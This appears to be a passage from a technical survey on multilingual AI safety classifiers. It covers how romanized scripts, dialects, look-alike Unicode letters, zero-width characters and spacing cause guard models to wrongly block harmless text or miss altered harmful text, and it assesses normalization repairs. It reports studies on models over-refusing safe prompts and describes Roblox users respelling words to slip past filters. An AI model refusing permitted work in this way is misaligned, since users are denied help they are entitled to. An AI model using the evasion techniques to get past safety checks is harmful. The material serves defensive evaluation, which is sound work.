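For assistants, the five-point scale in AnswerCarefully is more informative than a count of refusals. More responses should score 3 if hiragana mainly confuses a model, and more should score 1 or 2 if the model understands the request but responds less cautiously. Human raters should score the responses, because the automatic judge in the joint exercise accepted 40 of the 81 Japanese responses from one model that humans had found unacceptable, and 19 of 30 from the other. The raters should see the normal spelling of the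 question beside each response so that the script doesn't influence them.

The 336 questions would be enough to detect a moderate effect. Suppose 32 responses go from safe to unsafe in hiragana and 12 go the other way, a net change of six percentage points. McNemar's test gives (|32 − 12| − 1)² / 44, or about 8.2. Because six forms are compared with normal spelling, a cautious threshold is about 7.0 instead of the usual 3.84, but the result would still be significant.

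Comparing the hiragana forms with and without spaces would help identify the cause. If adding spaces restores safe responses, the model probably had trouble separating the words. If it doesn't, the model may not connect the kana spellings with the same words in kanji, or its safety training may not carry over to them. A multiple-choice test of the question's meaning, like the one Bin Safi used for Arabizi and ITRANS, could help distinguish between those two explanations.

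## Harmless text that is wrongly blocked

A safety classifier may flag a harmless message in Latin letters because it contains a word that also has a harmful meaning, or because it is about a war, rather than because of its script. Better handling of scripts helps only if the script caused the flag.

### Three causes and a way to tell them apart

False positives can come from the written form, a word with several meanings, the dialect or the topic. Elswah (2024) gives an example of a dialect difference in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology: قرعة means a pumpkin in Tunisia and a bottle of water in Algeria.

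| Cause | Harmless example | Change that should remove the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Written form | *mujhe pani chahiye* ("I need water") | write it in Devanagari |
| Word with several meanings | "How do I kill a Python process?" | replace *kill* with *stop* |
| Dialect or topic | a Tunisian recipe for قرعة | use the standard Arabic word, or change the subject |

Rewriting the same words in the standard form and running the classifier again tests for the first cause. If the classifier flags *mujhe pani chahiye* but passes मुझे पानी चाहिए, the Latin letters caused the flag. If it flags both, the cause is the words or the subject. A second rewrite can then replace one suspicious word, or put dialect words into standard Arabic, with everything else unchanged.

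If one wrongly blocked message passes after conversion to another script, that is weak evidence that the script caused the block, because any small edit can push a borderline score below the threshold. Suppose a guard flags 200 of 10,000 harmless romanized messages. After conversion to Devanagari, it flags 50 of those 200 and ten others, for a total of 60. Conversion removed 150 flags and added ten, so Latin letters account for a net 140. The 50 messages flagged in both scripts need another explanation.

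In the Bangla experiment by Kabir and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged roughly 138 safe prompts written in Latin letters. It can have flagged at most seven of these in Bangla script too, so the Latin letters explain at least 131 of the flags. IndicGuard flagged more safe prompts in Bangla script than in Latin letters. Researchers also reported in 2024 that a model refused harmless romanized Arabic on copyright grounds.

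The test is harder to apply to dialects. Rewriting a Tunisian Arabizi message in standard Arabic changes both the script and the words, so if the flag disappears, either change could be the reason. The first rewrite should therefore keep the Tunisian words and change only the script.

### Banned strings inside harmless words

A keyword filter that bans *rat* also catches *decorate*, unless it checks for a space on each side. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a filter that looks for 京都 (Kyoto) will find it in 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis), which consists of 東京 (Tokyo) and 都 (metropolis).

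ConceptDoppler, a 2007 research project, tested which Chinese terms made China's national firewall cut a web connection. Three of the blocked terms it found were harmless but contained a shorter string that the firewall also blocked.

| Harmless term | Chinese | String inside it | What the string means |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Union of Geological Sciences | 国际地质科学联合会 | 学联 | student federation |
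| North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state | 北莱茵-威斯特法伦 | 法伦 | sounds like *Falun* |
| Deauville, a French town | 多维尔 | 多维 | Duowei, a Chinese newspaper based in the US |

The match in the geologists' name crosses a word boundary. 学联 combines the last character of 科学 ("science") with the first character of 联合会 ("union"). The other two strings are parts of longer foreign names that Chinese spells by sound.

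The German case is also a side effect of a defence against homophones. The usual spelling of the religious movement Falun Gong begins with 法轮, and censors had probably banned 法伦 to catch people who replaced 轮 with a character that sounds the same. The team confirmed that 法伦 alone triggered the block. For the other two terms, the explanation is inferred from the blocking of both the long and the short string.

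These cases are nearly 20 years old and come from political censorship, but any filter that matches strings can make the same mistake. The Chinese standard for AI services still calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords. As a rough guide, 3,000 common characters can form nine million pairs, so in random text, 10,000 two-character keywords would produce about one accidental match per 1,000 characters. The same number of three-character keywords would produce about one per 2.7 million characters. Real text isn't random, so the actual rates will differ, but short keywords are much more likely to block harmless text.

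A program can avoid matches across word boundaries by splitting the text into words first. That works for 科学 and 联合会, but it's less reliable when people replace characters. *Handling Exceptions in NG List-Based Keyword Filtering*, a Japanese developer's post, instead uses a list of exceptions, which protects only the words someone has thought to include. In its example, a ban on *baku* also blocks *baku-agari* ("sky-high").

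Words from different languages can also look the same in Latin letters. The Japanese word 果て ("end") becomes *hate*. A filter that bans *shine* because it spells the Japanese insult 死ね ("die") would also block the English verb. Abbreviations have the same problem, since *kms* can mean "kilometres" or, in English slang, "kill myself".

The romanized Japanese word *hate* and the abbreviation *kms* look like words with several meanings. But writing 果て in Japanese script or spelling out *kilometres* removes the ambiguity, so the written form is the cause. A filter could identify the language first and then use the right word list, but this is difficult when a message is short or mixes languages. Rules against mixed scripts can also flag messages that mix languages.

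### Arabic posts on Facebook and Instagram

The main investigations into wrongly removed Arabic posts didn't compare written forms. They are about language, dialect and topic.

Meta hired the consultancy BSR to review its moderation of Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR's 2022 review found that Meta made more wrongful removals per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Its systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which partly follow US law, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up.

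BSR published no error rates and had no data on how often posts in either language actually broke the rules, so its finding doesn't show that the Arabic classifier was less accurate than a Hebrew one would have been. A system that checks more posts makes more mistakes even at the same error rate.

In one of the clearest errors, a worker at an outside contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results, even though people widely used it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Writing the name in a different script wouldn't distinguish the mosque from the brigade.

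Dialect may have caused other errors. BSR thought Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than other dialects. The classifiers had also been trained on the decisions of human reviewers, who may not have understood the dialect. BSR didn't measure how dialect affected accuracy, but recommended that Meta look into it.

A wrongful removal also left a strike on the user's account, which could make the account harder to find and its later posts less visible. The strike stayed unless the user appealed successfully.

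Meta has since changed several of these practices. Meta (2023) reported that its own experts now had to approve new keywords, and that it knew of no comparable error since. It had also launched a Hebrew classifier. It studied whether to build a classifier for specific Arabic dialects and decided to add software that recognises the dialect.

Meta (2024) replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations, which critics had called too broad, with a ban on "glorification". It also accepted its Oversight Board's advice on *shaheed*, a word often translated as "martyr" that people also use for victims of violence or disasters. Meyer (2024), in *Meta reverses policy on a controversial Arabic term*, reported the change on *shaheed* in July.

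Since November 2024, Meta has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented and plans no further action on four. It expects the dialect system to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't check whether it has. Two years after the BSR report, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 complained in its statement *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still over-moderating content about Palestine.

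Elswah's study of Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia combines 14 interviews, five focus groups and a survey of 111 users. About 40% of those surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, and most of them suspected political reasons. Nobody checked whether the posts had broken the rules, so the 40% isn't a false positive rate.

Many content creators reported that Instagram instantly hid comments containing *Allah Akbar* ("God is the greatest"). People say it in prayer and to express joy, but it also appears in terrorist contexts. If the creators were right, this is another case where a phrase has several meanings, and writing it in a different script wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

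Human moderators also make dialect errors. The moderators Elswah interviewed received posts from any Arab country, regardless of their own dialect. A TikTok moderator described reviewing about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each decision. With so little time, a Tunisian moderator could easily misread an Algerian post.

The study gives one reason to expect errors caused by the written form, which is that training data contains too few examples of Arabizi and mixed languages. It didn't test whether such posts were more likely to be removed than the same posts in Arabic script. Some users left the dots off Arabic letters to avoid removals, but that doesn't show how often the filters were wrong.

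Elswah (2023), in *Does AI Understand Arabic?*, argues that Facebook over-moderates some Arabic content and leaves up other content that breaks the rules. Making the filter stricter or more lenient for all content would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

### Japanese questions that sound dangerous

The Japanese Safety Boundary Test by 黒澤 and colleagues pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. One safe prompt asks how to rob a bank in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The test doesn't vary script or language, so it measures how models handle meaning and context in ordinary Japanese.

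The experiment used 120 prompts, half of them safe, covering five types of request and 12 kinds of risk. Eight models answered, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3. In the published example of a safe prompt, a refusal scores 0. If all refusals of safe prompts are scored this way, the average score on those prompts limits how many answers could be refusals. For example, an average of 1.76 means at most 41% were refusals, because the other answers can't score more than 3.

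| Type of safe prompt | Average score | Highest possible share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an unsafe text, such as changing its style | 1.76 | 41% |
| Fiction and games | 1.89 | 37% |
| Public facts and statistics | 2.42 | 19% |
| Definitions | 2.61 | 13% |
| Historical events | 2.66 | 11% |

The true shares are probably lower, since answers also lose points for unnatural Japanese or missing information. Each row covers only 12 prompts, so the order of the middle rows could easily change with different prompts.

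Small changes in scoring mattered too. As the grader, GPT-4o sometimes counted "I don't know" as a refusal. After the team corrected the scoring instructions, GPT-4o's own average as a test subject rose from 2.51 to 2.67. That gain of 0.16 is as large as its original lead over the second-best model, Qwen2.5. Human raters' average scores for the same answers also varied, from 2.30 to 2.72.

LLM-jp-3-13B and a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 had the same overall score of 2.17, but LLM-jp-3-13B did better on unsafe prompts and the Llama model did better on safe ones. 黒澤 and colleagues attribute LLM-jp-3's result largely to its training on AnswerCarefully. Under that dataset's policy, a model shouldn't answer even a question about the best weapon against a video game monster. The boundary test counts such questions as safe, so a refusal that follows the dataset's policy can be an error on the test.

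### What safety training costs in different languages

A model can also give a worse answer to a harmless question instead of refusing it. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both effects by comparing each of four open models with a copy that lacked its refusal direction. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts that sound risky, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

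GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the copy's win rate, and the extra cost for a language is the copy's win rate in that language minus its win rate in English. The table also shows how often the original models refused the hardest 100 prompts.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese | Refused, Arabic | Extra safety cost, average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
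| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 37% | 46% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12% | 25% | 25% | +10.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 10% | 14% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 17% | 22% | 14% | −10.3 points |

The paper's abstract says that non-English users "consistently" fare worse, but the results clearly support this for only two of the four models. The −10.3 for Qwen3 comes from tests with its reasoning mode off. In a second set of Qwen3 results, the average difference is about −1, which still doesn't support the claim.

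For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the extra loss in answer quality does seem connected to safety training. On ordinary prompts that don't sound risky, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Differences in answer length explain about 30% of the extra loss. On the easier prompts, refusals accounted for little of the loss, so counting refusals would miss most of it. The judge mostly preferred the copy's answers because they were more usable or more complete.

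The word "cost" can mislead because, on average, the judge still preferred the original Gemma model to the copy in both languages. Across the three prompt sets, the copy won an average of 17.5% of comparisons in English and 36.9% in Arabic, perhaps because removing the refusal direction also damaged it in other ways. The copy won more than half the time only on the hardest Arabic prompts, at 53%.

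Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with English safety examples. This time, harmless text was wrongly blocked more often in English (57.9%) than in the other four languages tested (41.6% on average). The language most affected seems to depend on how developers train the model.

All the Arabic prompts were in Arabic script, so the study varied the language but not the written form. Its method would also work for Arabizi, with Arabic script instead of English as the baseline.

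### Why a small rise in false positives affects so many people

In this invented example, people send a service a million romanized messages a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The company makes its guard stricter on Latin letters, which raises the share of harmful messages it catches from 60% to 90% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked, of 1,000 | 600 | 900 | 300 |
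| Harmless messages blocked, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 29,970 | 19,980 |

The stricter guard blocks about 67 more harmless messages for each additional harmful one it catches. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, it would catch 15 more harmful messages for each additional harmless one it blocks, so such a test could make the stricter guard look like an obvious improvement.

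The trade-off can be much worse with measured error rates. In the Bangla experiment, Llama Guard 3 caught 5.5 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, but its false positive rate was also 18.8 points higher. In the same million messages, it would block 55 more harmful messages and about 188,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 3,400 harmless messages for each additional harmful one. The false positive rate for everyday chat could be quite different.

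A 3% false positive rate affects far more than 3% of users. If someone sends 20 harmless messages a day and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one block that day is 46%, compared with 18% at a 1% rate. In practice the errors will cluster, because the filter will repeatedly block messages from a person whose name or home town contains a banned string.

The extra blocks may not stop people who want to get a harmful request through, because they can try another spelling after the first one fails. But a user who types Hindi in Latin letters out of habit may not know that the spelling caused the block.

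## Punctuation, width and invisible characters, and what Unicode normalization repairs

Some users can't tell what caused a block because their message looks normal. Phones often turn the straight apostrophe in *don't* into a curly one, and text copied from a web page can contain invisible characters. Other changes are visible but easy to overlook, such as full-width letters or a full stop inside a word.

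### How similar text produces different tokens

| Version | What is different | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | nothing | 5 | 5 |
| wаter | the *a* is a Cyrillic letter | 5 | 6 |
| wa​ter | an invisible zero-width space follows the *a* | 6 | 8 |
| ｗａｔｅｒ | the letters are full-width | 5 | 15 |
| w.a.t.e.r | full stops separate the letters | 9 | 9 |

An exact keyword filter for *water* matches only the first version, and a tokenizer that doesn't normalize the text first has to build the others from smaller pieces. Extra spaces can also change the tokens, because many tokenizers store a word together with the space before it.

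In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three common tokenizers split words with look-alike letters into fragments rather than replacing them with an "unknown" token, so the model still received part of the word. Undotted Arabic words can be replaced with that token.

Programs that linguists use to count words have similar trouble. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) added emoji and look-alike letters to the sentence "No matter what, love is love!" A person would count eight items in the result, but one program counted nine and two others counted 13.

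Guard models can miss harmful text altered in these ways, and classifiers can also misjudge harmless text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, with thresholds each set to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents. After they inserted zero-width characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human documents. That detector scores how predictable a text is to a language model, and a repeated invisible character is probably easy to predict.

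A test that altered only the machine-written text would have missed this failure. The detector had a 0.996 chance of scoring a random machine text above a random human one when only the machine text contained zero-width characters, but a 0.576 chance when both did. Guessing would give 0.5. A guard tested only on altered harmful prompts could look good for the same reason.

### What people type on Roblox

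Roblox is a game platform popular with children, and its chat filter replaces blocked text with # signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and extracted about two million messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked text in 4.3% of the messages.

To find out how people respond to the filter, the team read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked. These users respelled words, replaced letters with digits or symbols, changed the spacing and used abbreviations. Many split a message over several lines, which defeats any repair that handles each line separately. One user added a full stop but also changed the spelling of a word, so the example doesn't show which change got the message through.

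The audit can't show how common these habits are, because the team chose users whose messages the filter had often masked. Many players are young children who misspell words anyway, so an odd spelling after a block isn't always an attempt to evade the filter.

The smallest changes would be nearly impossible to find with this method. The team recovered the messages from video with text-recognition software. Invisible characters don't show up in a picture, and the software would probably transcribe a Cyrillic *а* as a Latin one. To remove repeats from consecutive frames, the team also deleted messages that were more than 85% similar to another message. If a user sent a 20-letter message again with one extra full stop, this filter would have treated it as a duplicate.

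Kaushik and Hasan recommend using pattern rules and approximate string matching for altered spellings, which would leave language models free for harm that develops over a conversation. But approximate matching can produce false positives, such as when a ban on *rat* also blocks *cat* because the filter allows one changed letter.

### Tests of spacing and punctuation

Tests that change only a prompt's punctuation are hard to find, but two studies tested spacing separately. In one, Shill and Nandi added extra spaces between words. Reducing each run of spaces to one restored all nine detectors to 90–100% of their original detection rates.

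Spaces inside words are harder to repair. *Baszta* (2026) presents a Polish safety classifier and a program that repairs text before classification. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.496 on the unaltered versions of the 520 test prompts.

| Change | Labels that changed, no repair | Labels that changed, after repair | Macro-F1, no repair | Macro-F1, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.477 | 0.496 |
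| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% | 0.409 | 0.485 |

Inserted spaces changed the most labels, and the program reversed most of those changes. Each prompt gets several labels, so the share of prompts with at least one changed label could be higher than these percentages. The repair can at best restore the classifier's original accuracy, which was modest.

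Some spacing can't be repaired with certainty. If a writer puts a space between all the letters, *n o w h e r e* could mean "nowhere" or "now here". Deleting full stops turns *w.a.t.e.r* back into *water*, but also turns "3.5 kg" into "35 kg".

Reversing leetspeak can damage romanized text. A program that reads 7 as *t* turns the Arabizi word *7abibi* ("my love") into *tabibi* ("my doctor"). *Baszta* protects numbers, links and email addresses from its repairs, but this doesn't cover words like *7abibi*. *Baszta* also shortens repeated characters. A rule that did this to double letters would turn the Japanese *obaasan* ("grandmother") into *obasan* ("aunt").

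### What each repair changes

| Repair | Input | Output | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | か followed by a separate voicing mark | が | full-width and half-width forms don't change |
| NFKC | ｗａｔｅｒ | water | a Cyrillic *а* stays Cyrillic |
| NFKC | ﾘﾝｺﾞ (apple) | リンゴ | りんご, 林檎 and *ringo* still differ from it |
| Look-alike mapping | wаter, with a Cyrillic *а* | water | ordinary Russian words change too |
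| Removing invisible characters | *water* with a zero-width space | water | Persian words and some emoji change too |
| Removing combining marks | مَطَر (rain) | مطر | Japanese and Hindi words change too |
| Mixed-script warning | wаter, with a Cyrillic *а* | a warning | the text is still altered |
| NFC or NFKC | pani (water) | pani | nothing connects it to पानी |
| NFC or NFKC | ٮحار (carpenter, seas or sailor) | ٮحار | the dots are still missing |

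The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines the forms NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD. All four first split characters into their parts and put any marks in a fixed order. NFD stops there, while NFC joins the parts again where it can. For example, a program can store the Japanese が (*ga*) as one code point or as か (*ka*) plus a voicing mark, and NFC turns both into the single code point.

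NFC causes little damage, but a keyword filter has to normalize its word list as well as the incoming text. For example, the Hindi letter क़ (*qa*) has its own code point, but every normalization form stores it as क plus a dot. A list entry containing the single code point would never match normalized text.

NFKD and NFKC also replace visual variants of a character, such as full-width letters, with the ordinary character. NFKC turns half-width katakana into ordinary katakana, so it merges two of the five forms of the Japanese word for "apple".

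NFKC can change the meaning of text as well as its appearance. It turns 10⁶ (a million) into 106, and a recipe's 1¼ cups into 11⁄4 cups, or eleven quarters. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text.

NFKC doesn't change look-alike letters, because a Cyrillic *а* is a different letter from a Latin *a*. It also doesn't change curly apostrophes or zero-width spaces. None of the four normalization forms changes text that is entirely ASCII, so romanized words such as *pani*, *7abibi* and *shui* stay the same, as does *w.a.t.e.r*.

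### Look-alike letters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) includes a table that maps look-alike characters to a shared form. To compare two strings, a program converts both to NFD, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its entry in the table and applies NFD again. If the results match, people could mistake one string for the other. For example, a fake *paypal* spelled with a Cyrillic *а* matches the real one.

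The standard says that developers should not use the table to normalize text. It was designed to compare names, and it changes ordinary words:

- The Russian сор ("litter") becomes *cop*.
- The digit 1 becomes the letter *l*, so "page 11" becomes "page ll".
- The Turkish *ılık* ("lukewarm") becomes *ilik* ("marrow"), because the table treats the dotless *ı* and the dotted *i* as equivalent.

Shill and Nandi measured how this affects detectors of AI-written text. They compared the full Unicode table with a hand-picked table of 47 pairs.

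| | 47 pairs | Full Unicode table |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters replaced | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection of text with look-alikes | 86% to 104% of the original rate | not restored |
| Detectors that flagged more unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full table probably did worse because it changes so much ordinary text. But the 61.8% is hard to reconcile with how closely the text matched the original after repair with the small table and the other steps. The two were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.988 out of 1.

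A table of look-alike characters that is too small can also reduce what a classifier catches. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) reports tests of fraud classifiers on emails with altered characters. One classifier caught 93.12% of the altered fraud emails with a full table and 50.72% with an empty one. Another caught about 99% with either table. These percentages don't count false alarms.

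A small table also suits a guard that handles several languages, because developers can check each pair. Even a small table can damage Russian text if it applies to every Cyrillic letter. Replacing a Cyrillic letter only when the rest of the word is Latin would repair *wаter* and leave *сор* alone, but it would miss words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

### Invisible characters with a purpose

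The zero-width space inside *water* serves no purpose, so a program can delete it. Two other invisible characters, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, are part of normal spelling in several languages, where they control whether neighbouring characters connect.

| Text | With the invisible character | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | نامه‌ای ("a letter") | نامهای ("names of") |
| Hindi | उद्‌घाटन ("inauguration"), with द and घ separate | उद्घाटन, the same word, in which some fonts merge the two letters |
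| Emoji | a face with spiral eyes | a face with crossed-out eyes, then a dizzy symbol |

The Persian example comes from the Unicode Consortium, and the emoji example from Di Cristofaro. In Hindi, the word keeps its meaning but its code points change, so it can get different tokens. The Sinhala spelling of *Sri Lanka* also needs a joiner to display correctly.

The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing these characters only where they are useful. One rule allows a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word نامه‌ای. A filter that followed these rules could keep that non-joiner and delete one from *water*. The rules are meant for identifiers such as usernames and domain names, so developers would need to test them on ordinary sentences.

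### Removing marks

Deleting the vowel marks from Arabic text restores the spelling most classifiers were trained on. A program that deletes every combining mark, whatever the language, does much more damage. A common version first converts the text to NFD or NFKD, which separates marks that are normally part of a letter, and then deletes those too.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | かぎ (*kagi*, "key") | かき (*kaki*, "persimmon") |
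| Hindi | कुल (*kul*, "total") | कल (*kal*, "tomorrow") |
| Hindi | कला (*kalā*, "art") | कल (*kal*, "tomorrow") |
| Hindi | काला (*kālā*, "black") | कल (*kal*, "tomorrow") |
| Arabic | سأل ("he asked") | سال ("it flowed") |
| Polish | sąd ("court") | sad ("orchard") |

In Japanese, removing the voicing mark turns *ga* into *ka* and *gi* into *ki*. Removing marks also deletes Hindi vowels, because Unicode classifies the vowel signs as marks. Some programs remove only "nonspacing" marks, which keeps the long *ā* in कला and काला but still turns कुल into कल.

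Even a repair meant for Arabic can go wrong. In the Arabic example, NFD splits أ into ا and a small sign called a hamza, and the program then deletes the hamza along with the vowel marks. A safer program would delete only a fixed list of vowel marks, without splitting the letters first.

Restoring missing marks is harder because the program has to guess. People often leave out Polish accents when typing quickly, so *sad* could mean "orchard" or "court". The repair program in *Baszta* deliberately leaves such text unchanged.

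### Mixed-script warnings

A system can also leave text unchanged and warn that it mixes scripts. The simplest rule warns if there is more than one script. This would flag most ordinary Japanese sentences, which combine kanji and hiragana.

The Unicode Consortium avoids this by treating Japanese as one writing system. One of its strictness levels, "moderately restrictive", allows Latin letters together with Japanese or one other common script, except Cyrillic and Greek, which have many letters that look Latin. The table applies both rules to the letters in each text and ignores spaces and hyphens.

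| Text | Meaning | Counting scripts | Moderately restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| りんごを食べる | eat an apple | warning | no warning |
| AIを使う | use AI | warning | no warning |
| मेरी shop | my shop | warning | no warning |
| β版 | beta version | warning | warning |
| USB-кабель | USB cable | warning | warning |
| wаter, with a Cyrillic *а* | water | warning | warning |
| ѕсоре, all in Cyrillic | looks like *scope* | no warning | no warning |
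| pani | water | no warning | no warning |

The Unicode rule is much better for Japanese and Hindi mixed with English, but it still flags normal Japanese such as β版 and normal Russian such as USB-кабель. It also misses words written entirely in look-alike characters. The standard has a separate check for those words, but according to the standard, that check also flags many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words.

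A warning is therefore weak evidence of evasion. The Unicode Consortium describes its data as one of several factors in deciding whether to alert a user. A system could reasonably respond to a mixed-script warning by sending the message for a closer check, but blocking the message outright would affect many people who write normally.

### Simplified and traditional Chinese

Unicode normalization doesn't convert between simplified and traditional characters, so systems use separate conversion tables. The conversion isn't one-to-one, since the simplified 发 corresponds to both the traditional 發 ("send out") and 髮 ("hair").

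| Simplified | Meaning | Correct traditional form | If 发 always becomes 發 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 发现 | discover | 發現 | 發現 |
| 头发 | hair | 頭髮 | 頭發 |

A keyword filter that lists 頭髮 would miss 頭發, a wrong conversion of 头发. Converters usually reduce such errors by looking up whole words in a dictionary. This works for 头发 but is less reliable when someone has replaced a character with a homophone, because the disguised word isn't in the dictionary.

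Converting traditional Chinese characters to simplified ones is more predictable than the reverse, but it loses distinctions. For example, 麵 ("noodles") and 面 ("face") both become 面. A classifier trained on simplified Chinese can usually distinguish the two meanings from context, because writers in mainland China already use 面 for both.

### Normalizing new text and training text

In October 2026, Mady and colleagues reported that normalization helps when a classifier is in use but can do harm when developers apply it to the training data. Their classifier, which detects AI-written English text, was trained partly on RAID, a collection that contains many altered copies of each document, including some with look-alike letters, zero-width spaces or extra spaces.

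Normalizing the training data turned these copies back into the originals, and the team's program then deleted them as duplicates. The classifier had no examples of these three changes left to learn from. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%.

The team trained classifiers on raw and normalized data and tested each on both. The table shows the share of AI-written texts the classifiers caught at a threshold that flags 1% of human-written texts.

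| Training data | Text to classify | All texts | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | – | – |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% | 96.98% |

Training the classifier on normalized text and then giving it raw input was clearly the worst combination, because the training data contained no altered characters. Normalizing the input almost eliminated the problem.

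The advantage of training on raw data is less certain when the input is normalized. The difference is about two points, based on one training run per combination, and three runs of the same setup differed by up to 10.68 points on this measure. A second version of the classifier, with extra features, also did better with raw training data, by about seven points. The classifiers trained on normalized data had fewer training examples, which could explain some of the difference.

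The result probably extends to guard models in English, since the invisible characters disrupt tokens in the same way. It is a poor guide for other languages. The program Mady and colleagues used removes all combining marks and invisible formatting characters, which would damage Hindi vowels and Persian spelling. They tested only English and say it is an open question whether the method works for other scripts.

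### Why the classifier and the assistant need the same text

Suppose a guard removes all marks before classifying a message, but the assistant receives the original. A user asks in Japanese where to buy a かぎ ("key"). The guard classifies a question about a かき ("persimmon"), while the assistant answers one about a key. If only one of the two words were harmful, the guard would mislabel the question that the assistant answers.

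The opposite mismatch is also possible. Only some tokenizers apply NFKC automatically. If the assistant's tokenizer does and the guard's doesn't, the assistant receives full-width text as plain words, while the guard has to classify it from fragments.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in systems built around language models, recommends testing whether the safety and production tokenizers handle invisible characters and look-alikes identically. It also recommends inspecting both the raw and the normalized text, logging every character that normalization removes or replaces, and raising an alert if normalization removed control or formatting characters from the raw text. If normalization deletes non-joiners, ordinary Persian text would trigger that alert constantly.

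The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to normalize each message once and send the result to both the guard and the assistant. This is reasonable for NFC, but with NFKC the assistant would receive the recipe with eleven quarters of a cup and might give a wrong answer.

A system can instead leave the text the assistant receives unchanged and have the guard check both the original and a repaired version. It blocks the message if the guard labels either version unsafe. Checking the original lets the guard judge exactly what the assistant will receive, and checking the repaired version helps it recognise disguised words. This doubles the guard's work and adds false positives. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in each version, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how many messages it flags in both.

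Guards that check an answer while the assistant is still writing it need to normalize the text again where the pieces meet. According to the Unicode Consortium, joining two normalized strings doesn't always produce a normalized string. For example, if one piece ends in か and the next begins with a voicing mark, the guard won't match the result with が unless it normalizes the joined text.

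## Recovering the meaning before judging, and training on many written forms

Unicode normalization leaves *pani* and *7abibi* unchanged, so a guard that has never learned these spellings can't recognize them. A system can convert or translate the message before the guard judges it, or classify the activations the message produces inside the assistant. Developers can also train the guard on more written forms.

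### Converting a message to its usual script

A converter has to identify the language, rewrite the message in that language's usual script and pass the result to a guard that handles that script well. How reliably it rewrites the message depends on how much information the spelling keeps.

| Text | Written form | Possible conversions |
|---|---|---|
| pAnI | ITRANS | पानी (water) |
| matar | Arabizi | مطر (rain) or مطار (airport) |
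| はし | hiragana | 橋 (bridge) or 箸 (chopsticks) |

ITRANS has a separate symbol for every Hindi vowel, so a program can convert each one using a lookup table. Arabic script gives the long *a* in "airport" its own letter and usually leaves out the short *a* in "rain", but many Arabizi writers type the same *a* for both. Kana records only the sound, so different words pronounced *hashi* are spelled the same way. A converter therefore has to guess from context which word an Arabizi or kana spelling represents.

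*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) describes the same difference between romanization schemes. Some are designed so that a program can reverse them, and others follow pronunciation. A reversible scheme turns the Russian name Чайковский (Tchaikovsky) into *Čajkovskij*, with one Latin letter for each Cyrillic one. A scheme for English speakers starts the name with *Ch*.

Even an exact table works only on text that follows its spelling rules. Most Hindi speakers type पानी as *pani*, which the ITRANS table turns into पनि, with two short vowels. The table would also convert the English word *shop* into Devanagari, so the program needs a language label for each word. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language identification, includes romanized Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian among its difficult cases, along with look-alike letters and leetspeak.

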